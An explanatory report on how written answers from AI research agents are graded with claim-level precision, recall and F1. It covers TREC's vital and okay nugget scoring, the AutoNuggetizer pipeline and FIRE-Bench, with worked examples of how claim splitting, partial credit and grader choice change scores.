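# Claim-level precision, recall and F1 for grading AI research agents, and the weighting of scores across task categories

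## How a written answer becomes precision, recall and F1

A research agent is an AI system that searches many sources over many steps and then writes an answer or a report. Google launched a commercial one in late 2024, OpenAI launched its own in February 2025, and several other companies have followed. People give these systems questions that can't be answered in one line, such as listing every animated film that meets a set of conditions or finding the earlier papers that already contain a given idea. *Characterizing Deep Research* (Java, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term "deep research" for questions that would take an ideal human expert more than ten minutes. It also separates finding the claims that answer the question from writing them up.

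A claim is one statement in an answer that someone can judge right or wrong on its own. Claim-level evaluation ignores the surrounding prose and compares the claims with a gold set, a benchmark's list of claims that is taken to be the correct and complete answer. Precision is the share of the answer's claims that are correct, recall is the share of the gold set that the answer contains, and F1 combines the two into a single number.

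### Why an answer key is not enough

Older question-answering benchmarks used exact match. A program strips capitals, punctuation and articles from the system's answer and marks it correct only if the remainder is identical to one of the gold answers. This works tolerably for a bare name or date but fails when the system writes sentences. For example, if the gold answer is "1995", then "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" counts as wrong. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) compared exact match with human judgement on the answers of 12 systems to 301 questions from a popular benchmark. InstructGPT, a language model of the time, scored 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% by human judgement. More than half of exact match's errors were answers that had the same meaning as a gold answer but used different words.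 Human judgement also changed the ranking. The best system by exact match (53.2%) fell behind another version of InstructGPT, which had scored 33.9% by exact match.

A more lenient method gives credit for the words that an answer shares with the gold answer. This score is also called F1, but unlike claim-level F1, it counts shared words rather than shared claims. The same InstructGPT answers scored 27.5% on this measure, still far below the human figure.

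The length of reports makes these problems worse. In the tests of *DeepResearchEval* (2026), an average report from DeepSeek's agent contained about 25 checkable statements, and one from Gemini-2.5-Pro Deep Research about 87. One option is to give the whole text to a judge model, a language model that decides whether an answer is right. According to the survey *Deep Research* (2025), most evaluations of long reports do something like this and ask for overall ratings of factual content, structure or readability. This deals with differences in wording, but length remains a problem. Kamalloo and colleagues found 47 wrong InstructGPT answers that contained material with no traceable source. A judge model built on InstructGPT accepted 30 of them, and GPT-4 accepted 9. Newer judges are better than these ones from 2023, but a single verdict on a text with 87 statements cannot show that, for example,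 60 of them are right.

*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) points out that checking each statement against sources catches unsupported statements but cannot lower the score for knowledge that the report leaves out. To penalize omissions, someone has to write down what a complete answer contains.

### From text to counts

*RAGChecker* (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure for evaluating systems that look up documents before they answer. Later benchmarks have adopted it, including the *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (2026). *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test whether agents can rediscover the findings of published machine learning papers.

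First, a language model extracts claims from the agent's answer, and from the gold text if that is not already a list. One gold finding in FIRE-Bench is that a language model's accuracy is highest when the document it must use is at the start or end of a long input, and lowest when the document is in the middle. That sentence contains at least two claims. FIRE-Bench calls for claims that each make a single quantitative, directional or comparative assertion, and uses the same extractor on both texts.

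The next step is matching, in which a judge model checks whether the other text entails each claim, meaning that the claim must be true if the text is. Matching doesn't depend on wording, so "Performance dips for documents in the middle" matches the second half of the finding above although the two share hardly any words.

The matches then give three counts:

- true positives (TP), the answer's claims that match a gold claim;
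- false positives (FP), the answer's claims that match nothing in the gold set;
- false negatives (FN), the gold claims that the answer lacks.

The names come from the study of classifiers, and "false positive" can mislead, because a claim may be true and still be absent from the gold set. Classifiers also have a fourth count, true negatives, which here would be all the irrelevant statements that the agent rightly did not write. Christen, Hand and Kirielle (2023), in *A Review of the F-Measure*, criticise F1 for ignoring true negatives in applications such as medical diagnosis, where it matters that healthy patients get a correct result. Ignoring them is an advantage when grading a written answer, because nobody can count the irrelevant statements an agent left out.

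The scores follow from the counts:

$$P = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad R = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

The last denominator is the number of claims in the answer plus the number in the gold set, so F1 is twice the number of matches divided by that total.

### A worked example

Suppose the gold set has 5 claims, and an agent's answer has 8 claims, 4 of which match. The table compares this answer with a padded version that adds 8 claims that match nothing, and with a short answer of 3 claims that all match.

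| Answer | Claims | TP | FP | FN | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.615 |
| Padded | 16 | 4 | 12 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.381 |
| Short | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.750 |

The padding lowers the agent's score by more than a third, although the reader can still find the same four gold claims. The short answer scores higher but gives the reader less information. The 8-claim answer would have to contain all five gold claims to beat it, which would give an F1 of 10/13, or 0.769. Whether this ranking is sensible depends on the four unmatched claims. Many readers would prefer the short answer if those claims are errors, but the ranking is wrong if they are true and useful and merely missing from the gold set. The three counts can't distinguish these cases.

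An agent can raise its expected F1 by including claims it is unsure of. Each added claim increases the denominator of F1 by 1, and increases the numerator by 2 if it matches a gold claim not yet covered. Adding a claim therefore raises the expected score whenever the chance of such a match is greater than half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.615, that threshold is about 0.31, so an agent would gain on average by adding guesses with a one-in-three chance of matching.

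The table assumes that answer claims and gold claims match one to one, but often they don't. Ru and colleagues therefore count matches separately for each metric. Precision is the share of answer claims that the gold text entails, and recall is the share of gold claims that the answer entails. If two of the four matching answer claims restate the same gold claim, precision stays at 4/8 but recall falls to 3/5, and F1 is 0.545. The formula with a single TP doesn't apply in such cases, so F1 has to be calculated from precision and recall.

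### Why the harmonic mean

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P+R). It is useful because a high value of one cannot make up for a very low value of the other. For example, an agent that wrote 500 claims and matched all 5 gold claims, each once, would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.01. The ordinary average of those is 0.505, while F1 is about 0.02.

The measure comes from document search. Van Rijsbergen (1979), in *Evaluation*, a chapter of the textbook *Information Retrieval*, was dissatisfied with earlier attempts to merge precision and recall, such as adding them, which he thought ad hoc. He began from a picture of two overlapping sets, the relevant documents A and the retrieved documents B, and measured the part where they fail to overlap:

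$$E = \frac{|A \,\Delta\, B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

Here A Δ B contains the claims that are in only one of the two sets, and F1 is 1 − E. In the worked example, 4 answer claims are unmatched and 1 gold claim is missing, so E is 5/13, or 0.385, and F1 is 0.615.

Van Rijsbergen did not think the picture justified the measure, and he added an argument about users, which he had first published in 1974. A user may give up one unit of precision for one more unit of recall, but will not go on making that trade at the same price. On a graph of precision against recall, the combinations that this user finds equally good then form a curve that bends towards the origin. The ordinary average gives straight lines, which would mean that the price never changes. An average of 1/P and 1/R gives curves of the right shape, and with equal weights it yields F1. (Unequal weights yield versions that favour recall or precision.)

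Christen and colleagues agree that the harmonic mean produces curves of this shape, but they don't accept this as a reason to choose it. The geometric mean, the square root of P times R, produces curves that bend the same way, so the choice of the harmonic mean looks arbitrary. DRBench Pro, by Huang and colleagues, uses a geometric mean to combine its scores for a report's breadth and depth. In the worked example, the geometric means are 0.632, 0.447 and 0.775, which give the same order as the harmonic means.

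The F-measure got its name later, apparently by mistake. In 1992 the organisers of MUC-4, a contest in which programs filled in forms from messages about terrorist incidents, needed one number to compare systems. Chinchor, in *MUC-4 Evaluation Metrics*, adopted van Rijsbergen's measure as the "F-measure". Christen and colleagues report a recollection that someone had taken the letter from a different function F in van Rijsbergen's book. Chinchor thought a system with 50% precision and 50% recall should beat one with 80% precision and 20% recall, and liked the measure because it ranks them that way, with scores of 0.50 and 0.32.

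A more serious complaint is that different kinds of failure can produce the same F1. Christen and colleagues give two classifiers with an identical F1 of 0.769. One has precision 0.942 and recall 0.650, and the other has precision 0.654 and recall 0.933. For a research agent, the first would be a cautious answer with gaps, and the second a fuller answer in which about a third of the claims match nothing. They advise always reporting precision and recall alongside F1, which seems right.

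### Empty answers

Some answers make the formulas divide zero by zero. An agent that returns nothing has recall 0, but its precision is 0/0. Christen and colleagues set precision to 0 in this case for convenience. If an agent writes eight claims and none matches, precision and recall are both 0, so 2PR/(P+R) is undefined. F1 calculated directly from counts avoids both problems and gives 0, which agrees with the convention in Zhang and Zhang's encyclopedia entry *F-Measure* (2009). Such zeros do occur in practice, as on a FIRE-Bench task about racial bias in medical predictions, where two of the four agents scored 0.0 on all three runs.

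Averaging precision across questions requires a rule for empty answers. If an agent answers nine questions with precision 0.80 each and returns nothing for the tenth, its average is 0.72 when the benchmark counts the empty answer as 0, and 0.80 when the benchmark skips it.

The gold set is empty when the correct answer is "there are none". If the agent also lists nothing, even the version in counts is 0/0. Counting that as 0 would give a correct answer the same score as an invented list. Chinchor dropped a form field from the totals when both the key and the system had left it blank. In a related case, Java and colleagues set the precision and recall of a claim's sub-claims (the details or sources attached to it) to 1 when it has none, so the claim is not penalized.

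### What the formulas leave open

Someone still has to decide what counts as one claim, since splitting a finding in two changes the denominators. The form of the gold claims is also unsettled. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) favours question-and-answer pairs over plain statements because one question can accept several valid answers.

The scores also depend on what counts as a match. Chinchor gave half credit for a partial match. The judge model in DRBench Pro can return the verdict "partially satisfied", which Huang and colleagues count as 0. If two of the four matches in the worked example were only partial, F1 would be 0.462 under Chinchor's rule and 0.308 under theirs.

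Gold sets come from different sources. Wang and colleagues take theirs from the results of published papers, and Huang and colleagues have a language model generate criteria from Wikipedia. For questions that ask for a list, Java and colleagues read the agents' answers and added valid items that their own list had missed. *Beyond Precision* (2026) uses a reference set only for recall, and measures precision by checking the answer's claims against retrieved evidence. If that evidence supported three of the four unmatched claims in the example, precision would rise to 7/8 and F1 to 0.836 without any change to the answer.

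A benchmark has many questions, so it needs a method for averaging their scores. Van Rijsbergen's chapter already distinguishes adding up the counts from all queries before dividing from scoring each query separately and averaging the scores. The two methods can give different results.

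## Partial credit and unequal importance in TREC's nugget scores

Ordinary recall gives every gold claim the same weight. An answer about AARP, an American organization for older people, would lose as much for omitting that it has more than 30 million members as for omitting that volunteers do most of its work. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) is a yearly test of search systems run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Since 2003, it has scored long answers against a list of gold claims, called nuggets. Its assessors write the list and mark which nuggets are essential. Since 2024, TREC has also had a scoring program that can give half credit when an answer contains only part of a nugget.

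### Vital and okay nuggets

The method began with definition questions such as "Who is Colin Powell?". Voorhees tried it on eight systems and 25 questions in *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*. For each question, an assessor read all the systems' responses and listed nuggets, which are facts that a response either contains or lacks. The assessor labelled a nugget "vital" if a good definition had to include it. Later papers call the other nuggets "okay", meaning worth having but not essential. The assessor then marked which nuggets each response contained, regardless of wording, and counted repeated nuggets only once.

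Voorhees wanted missing a vital nugget to lower a system's score and missing an okay one to have no effect, so recall counts only vital nuggets.

Precision was harder to measure, because it requires the total number of facts in the response. Assessors in a trial found these so difficult to count that Voorhees gave up on counting them. One example is the fragment "stars on Sunday in ABC's remake of 'Rear Window'", which could contain one fact or several. Voorhees used length as a crude substitute. Each nugget in the response, vital or okay, adds 100 characters, not counting spaces, to the response's allowance, and precision falls once the response exceeds it.

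If a response of length $l$ contains $r$ vital and $a$ okay nuggets, and the list has $v$ vital nuggets, then:

$$R = \frac{r}{v} \qquad \alpha = 100\,(r+a) \qquad P = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } l < \alpha \\ 1 - \dfrac{l-\alpha}{l} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The second case simplifies to α/l, the allowance divided by the length. The final score is a version of F1 that favours recall:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(\beta^2+1)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

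Setting β to 1 gives F1. Voorhees used a β of 5 in the pilot and called the value arbitrary. TREC kept 5 for 2003 and changed to 3 in 2004, which gives 10PR/(9P + R), the formula in Voorhees's *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track*. In this weighted harmonic mean, recall has 9/10 of the weight when β is 3 and 25/26 when β is 5. The 2004 overview loosely describes recall as matched nuggets divided by vital nuggets, which could exceed 1 if okay nuggets counted. The pilot paper and the official definition count only vital nuggets in the numerator. Lin and Demner-Fushman (2006) reproduce the official definition in *Will Pyramids Built of Nuggets Topple Over?*

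One of the pilot's questions was "Who is Christopher Reeve?". The assessor listed six nuggets and marked three as vital: that Reeve was an actor, had an accident, and had treatment. One response contained the first two and an okay nugget about Reeve's activism, so its recall was 2/3 and its length allowance was 300 characters. The response was about 170 characters long, which gave it a precision of 1 and an F of 0.675 with a β of 5, or 0.690 with a β of 3. About a third of the text, including the "Rear Window" fragment, matched no nugget. This didn't lower the score, and a false statement of the same length wouldn't have lowered it either.

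### What the length allowance rewards

The effect of β is easier to see in a longer answer. NIST's list for AARP had nine nuggets, four of them vital. Suppose a 500-character response contains two vital nuggets and one okay nugget. The table compares it with three variants.

| Response | Vital | Okay | Length | Recall | Precision | F1 | F, β = 3 | F, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 1 | 500 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.545 | 0.508 | 0.503 |
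| Without the okay nugget | 2 | 0 | 500 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.444 | 0.488 | 0.495 |
| Without one vital nugget | 1 | 1 | 500 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.308 | 0.260 | 0.254 |
| Twice as long, no new nuggets | 2 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.375 | 0.469 | 0.488 |

With a β of 3, losing a vital nugget roughly halves the score, while losing the okay nugget lowers it by 0.02 and doubling the length without adding a nugget lowers it by 0.04. This favors long answers. If the extra 500 characters contained a third vital nugget, the score would rise to 0.690, so doubling the length raises the expected score whenever the chance of finding one is above 18%. Under F1, the longer response would score less than the original even with the third vital nugget, at 0.522.

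The choice of β also changed the ranking of the systems in the pilot. One terse system, whose responses averaged 165 characters, ranked fourth with a β of 5 and first when Voorhees lowered β.

The same 2004 track used ordinary F1 for questions that asked for a list. Items on a list are easy to count, so precision could be calculated directly.

### One assessor's labels

A single NIST assessor decided which nuggets were vital, and some questions had only one. For the target "F16", a fighter aircraft, the only vital nugget was "First F16s built in 1974", so a response without that fact scored zero, whatever else it contained. Lin and Demner-Fushman found that the median score was zero on 22 of 50 questions in 2003, 41 of 64 in 2004 and 44 of 75 in 2005. On each of those questions, at least half of the systems' responses scored zero.

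To find out how much the results depended on the assessor, they had nine more people label every nugget from the three years as vital or okay. They then rescored all the runs (a run is one system's answers to all the questions) with each person's labels and compared the resulting rankings with the official one using Kendall's τ, which depends on how many pairs of runs two rankings put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. Researchers in the field usually consider 0.8 good and aim for 0.9.

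The average τ was 0.896 for 2003, 0.920 for 2004 and 0.884 for 2005, and the lowest for any one person was 0.841. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.884 means that about 6% of pairs change order, or roughly 150 of the 2,556 pairs among the 72 runs of 2005. A change of assessor therefore leaves the broad ranking intact but may reverse the order of runs with close scores. Voorhees similarly warns in the 2004 overview that, with 50 questions, two runs had to differ by 0.1 for 95% confidence that the difference was real, and few of the 2003 runs were that far apart.

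Lin and Demner-Fushman's remedy was to let several assessors vote. They call the result a nugget pyramid. A nugget's weight $w$ is the number of assessors who consider it vital, divided by the highest such number for that question. Recall becomes the weight of the nuggets in the response divided by the weight of the whole list:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{\text{matched}} w}{\sum_{\text{all}} w}$$

The votes don't change precision. For AARP, ten assessors' votes gave a weight of 1.0 to "Largest seniors organization", 0.7 to 0.9 to the other three vital nuggets, and 0 to 0.2 to the okay nuggets. A 500-character response that contains all five okay nuggets and no vital ones originally scores 0. With the votes, its recall is 0.5/3.9, or 0.128, and its F score with a β of 3 is 0.14.

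The pyramid ranking was closer to the individual assessors' rankings, with an average τ of 0.936, 0.941 and 0.927 for the three years. Part of this gain is automatic, because the weights include each assessor's own votes. The drop in the number of questions with a median score of zero, to 17, 23 and 27, is better evidence. Adding a second assessor produced most of the gain in agreement, but most of the reduction in zeros required about five assessors.

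TREC tried the pyramids alongside the official scores in 2006, and Dang and Lin (2007) analysed the results in *Different Structures for Evaluating Answers to Complex Questions*. One assessor labelled the same nuggets twice and, for a question about Prince Edward's wedding, called "The couple had a long courtship" vital the first time and okay the second. Across 59 runs, the pyramid and single-assessor scores correlated at 0.987 when averaged over all questions, but at 0.870 on individual questions. Of the 1,711 pairs of runs, 617 differed significantly under the pyramid scores, compared with 557 under the single assessor's labels.

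Dang and Lin object that their own method's weights describe a "mythical average user." One can instead calculate F separately with each assessor's labels and average the results, so that each score in the average reflects what one person wanted. This made little difference, since the two methods' scores had a correlation of 0.985 even on individual questions.

### AutoNuggetizer

In 2024 TREC started a track on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which systems search a fixed collection of documents and write an answer with citations. The first year had 301 questions and a limit of 400 words per answer. Writing a nugget list by hand took NIST's assessors about two and a half hours per question, according to Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, and someone then had to compare every answer with the list. AutoNuggetizer is a program that gives both jobs to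 a language model. Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues (2024), in *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, describe the first version, which used GPT-4o:

1. A model, or a NIST assessor, picks out the passages that are at least related to the question.
2. GPT-4o reads these passages in batches and keeps updating a list of up to 30 nuggets, each at most 12 words long.
3. GPT-4o labels each nugget vital or okay, and the program keeps the 20 most important.
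4. GPT-4o compares the list with an answer, up to ten nuggets at a time, and gives each nugget the label "support", "partial support" or "not support".

"Support" here means that the answer contains the nugget, and it has nothing to do with whether a source backs the answer up. The program turns the label of each nugget $i$ into a number $s_i$, which is 1 for support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 otherwise. (LiveDRBench, the benchmark by Java and colleagues, has a finer scale of agreement, from 0 to 3.) With $n_v$ vital and $n_o$ okay nuggets, the vital score V, the all-nugget score A and the weighted score W are:

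$$V = \frac{\sum_{\text{vital}} s_i}{n_v} \qquad A = \frac{\sum_{\text{all}} s_i}{n_v+n_o} \qquad W = \frac{\sum_{\text{vital}} s_i + 0.5\sum_{\text{okay}} s_i}{n_v + 0.5\,n_o}$$

Each has a strict version in which partial support counts as 0. The track's main measure is strict V, the share of vital nuggets that the answer fully contains.

All six scores are forms of recall. AutoNuggetizer dropped the length allowance, so these formulas don't penalize padding or false statements, and only the word limit caps length. Longer answers generally scored higher in 2024.

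### One answer under six scores

Pradeep and colleagues print the labels from two gradings of one real answer, which GPT-4o wrote in response to the question "how did african rulers contribute to the triangle trade". In the automatic grading, the model wrote 15 nuggets and assigned the labels. In the other, a NIST assessor edited the model's draft into 18 nuggets and assigned the labels by hand.

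On the automatic list, the answer fully contains 4 of the 9 vital nuggets and partly contains 3. It fully contains 2 of the 6 okay nuggets and partly contains the other 4. On the assessor's list, it contains 1 of 6 vital nuggets and 4 of 12 okay ones, and the assessor did not use the partial label at all. The scores follow from these counts:

| Score | Automatic | NIST assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Vital, strict | 4/9 = 0.444 | 1/6 = 0.167 |
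| Vital, half credit | 5.5/9 = 0.611 | 1/6 = 0.167 |
| All, strict | 6/15 = 0.400 | 5/18 = 0.278 |
| All, half credit | 9.5/15 = 0.633 | 5/18 = 0.278 |
| Weighted, strict | 5/12 = 0.417 | 3/12 = 0.250 |
| Weighted, half credit | 7.5/12 = 0.625 | 3/12 = 0.250 |

Half credit raises the automatic scores by about 0.2. The choice of grader matters even more, partly because the nugget lists differ and partly because the model and the assessor judge the same nuggets differently. Both lists contain the nugget "African rulers transported captives to coastal slave forts". The answer mentions transporting captives "to the coast" but not forts. The model marked this nugget as supported, and the assessor marked it as absent. The assessor was more lenient about firearms, giving full credit for the answer's mention of guns among the goods that rulers received, while the model gave partial credit.

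A partial label also doesn't show whether the rest of the nugget is missing or wrong. The model's instructions apply the label to a nugget that the answer "partially captured", so an answer that gives the right event without a date and one that gives it with a false date could both receive 0.5.

TREC checks for unsupported statements by comparing each sentence of an answer with the document it cites, and it keeps these scores separate from the nugget scores. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, use the same values of 1, 0.5 and 0, for full, partial and no support. In their example, the first of an answer's three sentences has a citation that partly supports it, the second has one that fully supports it, and the third has none. Weighted precision divides the total of 1.5 by the two citations, which gives 0.75, and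 weighted recall divides it by the three sentences, which gives 0.5.

### Agreement with human graders

Automatic nugget scores rank whole systems much as human assessors do, but they are unreliable on single questions. *The Great Nugget Recall* compared the two on 45 runs from 2024. On the 36 questions for which assessors had edited the model's nuggets, the rankings by strict vital score had a τ of 0.887. When τ was calculated separately for each question, the average was 0.490. On another 20 questions, for which assessors had written the nuggets from scratch, τ for whole runs was 0.727. The smaller number of questions explains some of that drop. The assessors who edited nuggets may also have stayed close to the model's draft of what a good answer should contain.

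Agreement on single questions improved when people kept control of the nuggets and the model only assigned labels, with the average τ per question rising from 0.490 to 0.662. This division of labour is useful because an assessor writes the list only once, but someone has to grade every new answer.

Most of the disagreement over labels concerned partial support. GPT-4o labeled 18.7% of the edited nuggets as partially supported, while the assessors labeled 6.6% that way. GPT-4o was also stricter, labeling 27.2% as fully supported compared with the assessors' 35.6%.

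In 2025, when the track had moved to questions of several sentences, GPT-4.1 assigned labels more leniently than NIST's assessors. The assessors graded 20 runs by hand on 22 questions, and all 20 had higher strict vital scores when GPT-4.1 applied the same nuggets. The assessors' top run rose from 0.39 to 0.48 and their second from 0.37 to 0.50, which reversed their order. In the published scores, 14 of the 190 pairs of runs change order when the model assigns the labels, and 19 when it also writes the nuggets. In the second case, the assessors' top run comes fifth. Upadhyay and colleagues likewise found the closest agreement on strict vital scores when only the assignment was automatic, and the weakest when a model had also judged which documents were relevant.

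They also report a coarser measure, which divides each question into subtopics and counts a subtopic as covered if the answer fully contains at least one of its nuggets. The best run by hand covered 70% of subtopics but only 39% of the vital nuggets. An answer can touch on most of a question's subtopics and still lack most of the facts the assessor thought essential.

The gap between human and automatic scores was much larger for one system in 2026. *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (2026) reports a vital score of 0.461 from human assessment and 0.077 from automatic assessment, on a batch of 25 questions. A gap like this makes the automatic score useless as an estimate of how much an answer covers, though it need not change the ranking if it affects all systems equally. *Decompose, Estimate, Select* (2026) gives error rates for a related task, in which a model links nuggets to the source documents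 that contain them. The model's links had a precision of about 69% and a recall of about 90% when measured against human assessment on the 2024 questions.

Even accurate coverage scores may not match what readers prefer. In 2026 NIST also had people compare reports side by side. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (Zendel, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports that two of the team's seven systems were in this comparison, one built on the open-weight model GLM-5 and one on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. In the first batch of 17 questions, assessors judged the reports as a whole and preferred the GLM-5 system, although its automated coverage was lower. In the second batch, assessors used nuggets as a guide and preferred the GPT-5.6-Sol system.

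## Matching free-text findings in FIRE-Bench

A TREC grader compares an answer with a list of short nuggets. In FIRE-Bench, the gold text is a passage from a published paper and the agent's answer is also prose, so a language model has to divide both into claims before it can count matches. The score therefore depends partly on how the model divides them.

### The tasks

Each of the 30 core tasks comes from a paper on how language models behave, usually published at a leading machine learning conference in 2024 or 2025. GPT-5 Pro breaks the paper into a tree, with the main research question at the root, narrower questions below it and single experiments at the leaves. Wang and colleagues pick the experiment behind a main figure or table and give the agent the question one level above it, along with the datasets and the measure to use. The agent doesn't see the paper's experimental design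 or conclusions.

In one task, the agent must find out how asking a model to correct itself affects its accuracy on mathematics, common-sense and multi-step questions. It can call each of two models up to 300 times. The agent designs the experiments, runs them and writes up its conclusions. These conclusions pose the same grading problem as those from web searches, although the work is different.

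Wang and colleagues ran four agents three times on each task, mostly in August 2025. Two were commercial coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5. The other two paired the open-source agent OpenHands with GPT-5 and with the smaller o4-mini.

### Extraction and entailment

FIRE-Bench uses GPT-5.2 to both extract and judge claims, and the gold text is the caption and prose that describe the chosen figure or table. The procedure comes from RAGChecker, for which Ru and colleagues used Llama 3 70B in both roles. FIRE-Bench omits the RAGChecker scores that trace errors to either the search or the writing.

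RAGChecker tests entailment in one direction for precision and in the other for recall, so a claim can count towards one and not the other. For example, one gold finding is that accuracy on long inputs is highest with the relevant document at either end and lowest with it in the middle. The claim "Accuracy depends on the document's position" counts towards precision because it follows from this finding, but it doesn't count towards recall because the finding doesn't follow from it. The reverse happens with a claim that accuracy was 0.534 near the start, 0.427 in the middle and 0.451 near the end. These numbers imply most of the finding, but the gold text doesn't contain them and so can't entail them. Under a strict test, an answer with only the vague claim or only the detailed one would have an F1 of 0.

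FIRE-Bench uses a looser criterion that allows for "semantic equivalence", and it compares each claim with individual claims instead of with the whole text. This can fail when the two texts divide the same content differently. For instance, if an agent's claim combines two gold claims, neither gold claim entails it alone, though the gold text as a whole does. Wang and colleagues also describe a gold claim as missed when it entails none of the agent's claims. Read literally, this definition checks entailment in the same direction as the precision test, so the vague claim about position would earn full recall.

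### Results and types of error

The table gives the average scores, in percent. The last four columns divide each agent's false positives into types.

| Agent | Precision | Recall | F1 | Contradicts the paper | Unrelated | Too general | Plausible alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | 52.1 | 48.3 | 46.7 | 65.5 | 10.9 | 12.7 | 10.9 |
| Codex (GPT-5) | 44.8 | 49.0 | 41.9 | 70.9 | 14.0 | 4.7 | 10.5 |
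| OpenHands (GPT-5) | 41.7 | 41.4 | 37.9 | 66.7 | 28.3 | 0.0 | 5.0 |
| OpenHands (o4-mini) | 36.8 | 36.6 | 31.9 | 42.0 | 47.7 | 5.7 | 4.5 |

Each value in the F1 column is an average of separate F1 scores, so it is lower than the harmonic mean of the precision and recall columns, which would be 50.1 for Claude Code. Codex found slightly more of the gold claims than Claude Code but made more claims that matched none of them.

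Scores varied widely between tasks and between runs. On a task about whether models can detect that they are being tested, Claude Code averaged 66.7 with a standard deviation of 47.1, which is what two perfect runs and a zero would give. Claude Code's average lead of 4.8 points over Codex has a standard error of about 4.3, calculated from per-task differences, so it is only weak evidence that Claude Code was better. On ten further tasks about computer vision and neural networks, Codex averaged 30.2, and OpenHands did worse with GPT-5 (13.3) than with o4-mini (23.4).

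True claims that the gold set lacks seem to lower agents' F1 only rarely in FIRE-Bench. False positives classed as plausible alternatives made up at most 10.9% of all false positives, and removing them would raise Claude Code's precision from about 52% to about 55%. A language model proposed explanations for the errors, and the authors reviewed them.

In RAGChecker's own results, by contrast, the best of the eight systems that Ru and colleagues tested had a precision of 62.0%, but passages it had retrieved entailed about 85% of its "incorrect" claims. Some of these claims were presumably irrelevant to the question, and others may have been correct additions to an incomplete gold answer. For six of the ten subject areas, GPT-4 had written the long gold answers by expanding short ones.

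Even when an agent contradicts the gold set, it may not have made a mistake. One FIRE-Bench task asks whether GPT-3.5 predicts higher medical costs and longer hospital stays for some racial groups. The gold finding that Wang and colleagues print for it is about recommendations for expensive procedures and "differences in patient perception", which doesn't quite match the question. One agent found no difference, which they attribute to its failure to remove racial cues from the medical notes before adding race labels. But another agent, whose answer they also print, says it removed such cues and still reports no significant difference, though only 182 of its 500 model responses were usable.

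### The check against human judgement

Wang and colleagues compared their automatic evaluation with human judgement on a 33% sample and report a precision of 0.95, a recall of 0.86 and an F1 of 0.89. These figures cover only the extraction of claims. A person and the program each extracted claims from the same agent conclusions, and human annotators then matched the two lists. Precision here is the share of the program's claims that the person also listed, and recall is the share of the person's claims that the program found. The figures don't measure how often GPT-5.2 correctly matches an agent's claims to a paper's findings.

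The remaining errors were mostly missing details. In an answer about self-correction, the person listed five claims and the program listed four. The program omitted the claim that GPT-3.5 showed "small, inconsistent" improvements on one dataset, so its F1 for that answer was 0.89.

The human annotators were sometimes generous in matching claims. One agent had found that accuracy was best when the relevant document came early, worst when it was in the middle, and slightly better again at the end. The program extracted the first two claims but replaced the third with a recommendation to put important content at the beginning. The annotators accepted this as a match and gave the extraction a perfect score. A stricter reader would have given it a precision and recall of 0.67. Because the improvement at the end is part of the paper's main finding, omitting it could make the agent lose credit for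 something it had discovered and written down.

### How splitting changes the score

The worked example near the start of this report had a gold set of 5 claims and an answer of 8 claims, 4 of which matched. The next table shows what happens when an extractor divides the same content differently. The table counts matches separately for precision and recall, as RAGChecker does.

| Change | Precision | Recall | F1 |
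|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.615 |
| One unmatched claim becomes three | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.533 |
| Two unmatched claims become one | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.667 |
| One matched claim becomes three that all match | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.686 |
| The missing gold claim becomes three | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.533 |

A finding carries more weight in the scores when the extractor splits it into more claims. If the extractor split every claim in both texts into three, and the pieces matched as the whole claims had, the scores would stay the same, but they change when it splits some claims more finely than others. In the answer on racial bias, for example, it extracted four claims from a single negative result: that no group had disproportionate predictions, that the differences were small, that they were not statistically significant, and that outputs were often identical. An agent that got this result wrong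 would have four false positives instead of one.

Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, measured the effect on a larger scale. They used FActScore, a metric that divides a text into claims and reports the percentage that Wikipedia supports. Twelve language models each wrote biographies of 500 people, and the researchers split these same biographies into claims in seven ways. Depending on the method, the average number of claims per biography ranged from 20.2 to 43.5, and the average score from 24.1% to 35.3%.

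Most of that range in scores comes from one bad splitter. It built claims from a grammatical analysis of each sentence and produced some nonsense, such as "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". GPT-4 ranked first among the 12 models with every other splitter but third with this one. The other six splitters gave average scores between 33.0% and 35.3%. The finest splitter produced more than twice as many claims as the coarsest, but both gave 33.0%.

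So finer splitting need not change an average much if it divides supported and unsupported claims at similar rates. But the conclusions printed as examples in FIRE-Bench contain only three to five claims each, so one extra split can change a score considerably. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023) compared the claims that people and ChatGPT extracted from the same sentences, and reports different numbers of claims for 66 of 277 sentences. ChatGPT produced more claims in 48 of these cases and fewer in 18.

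### Repeated claims and lost context

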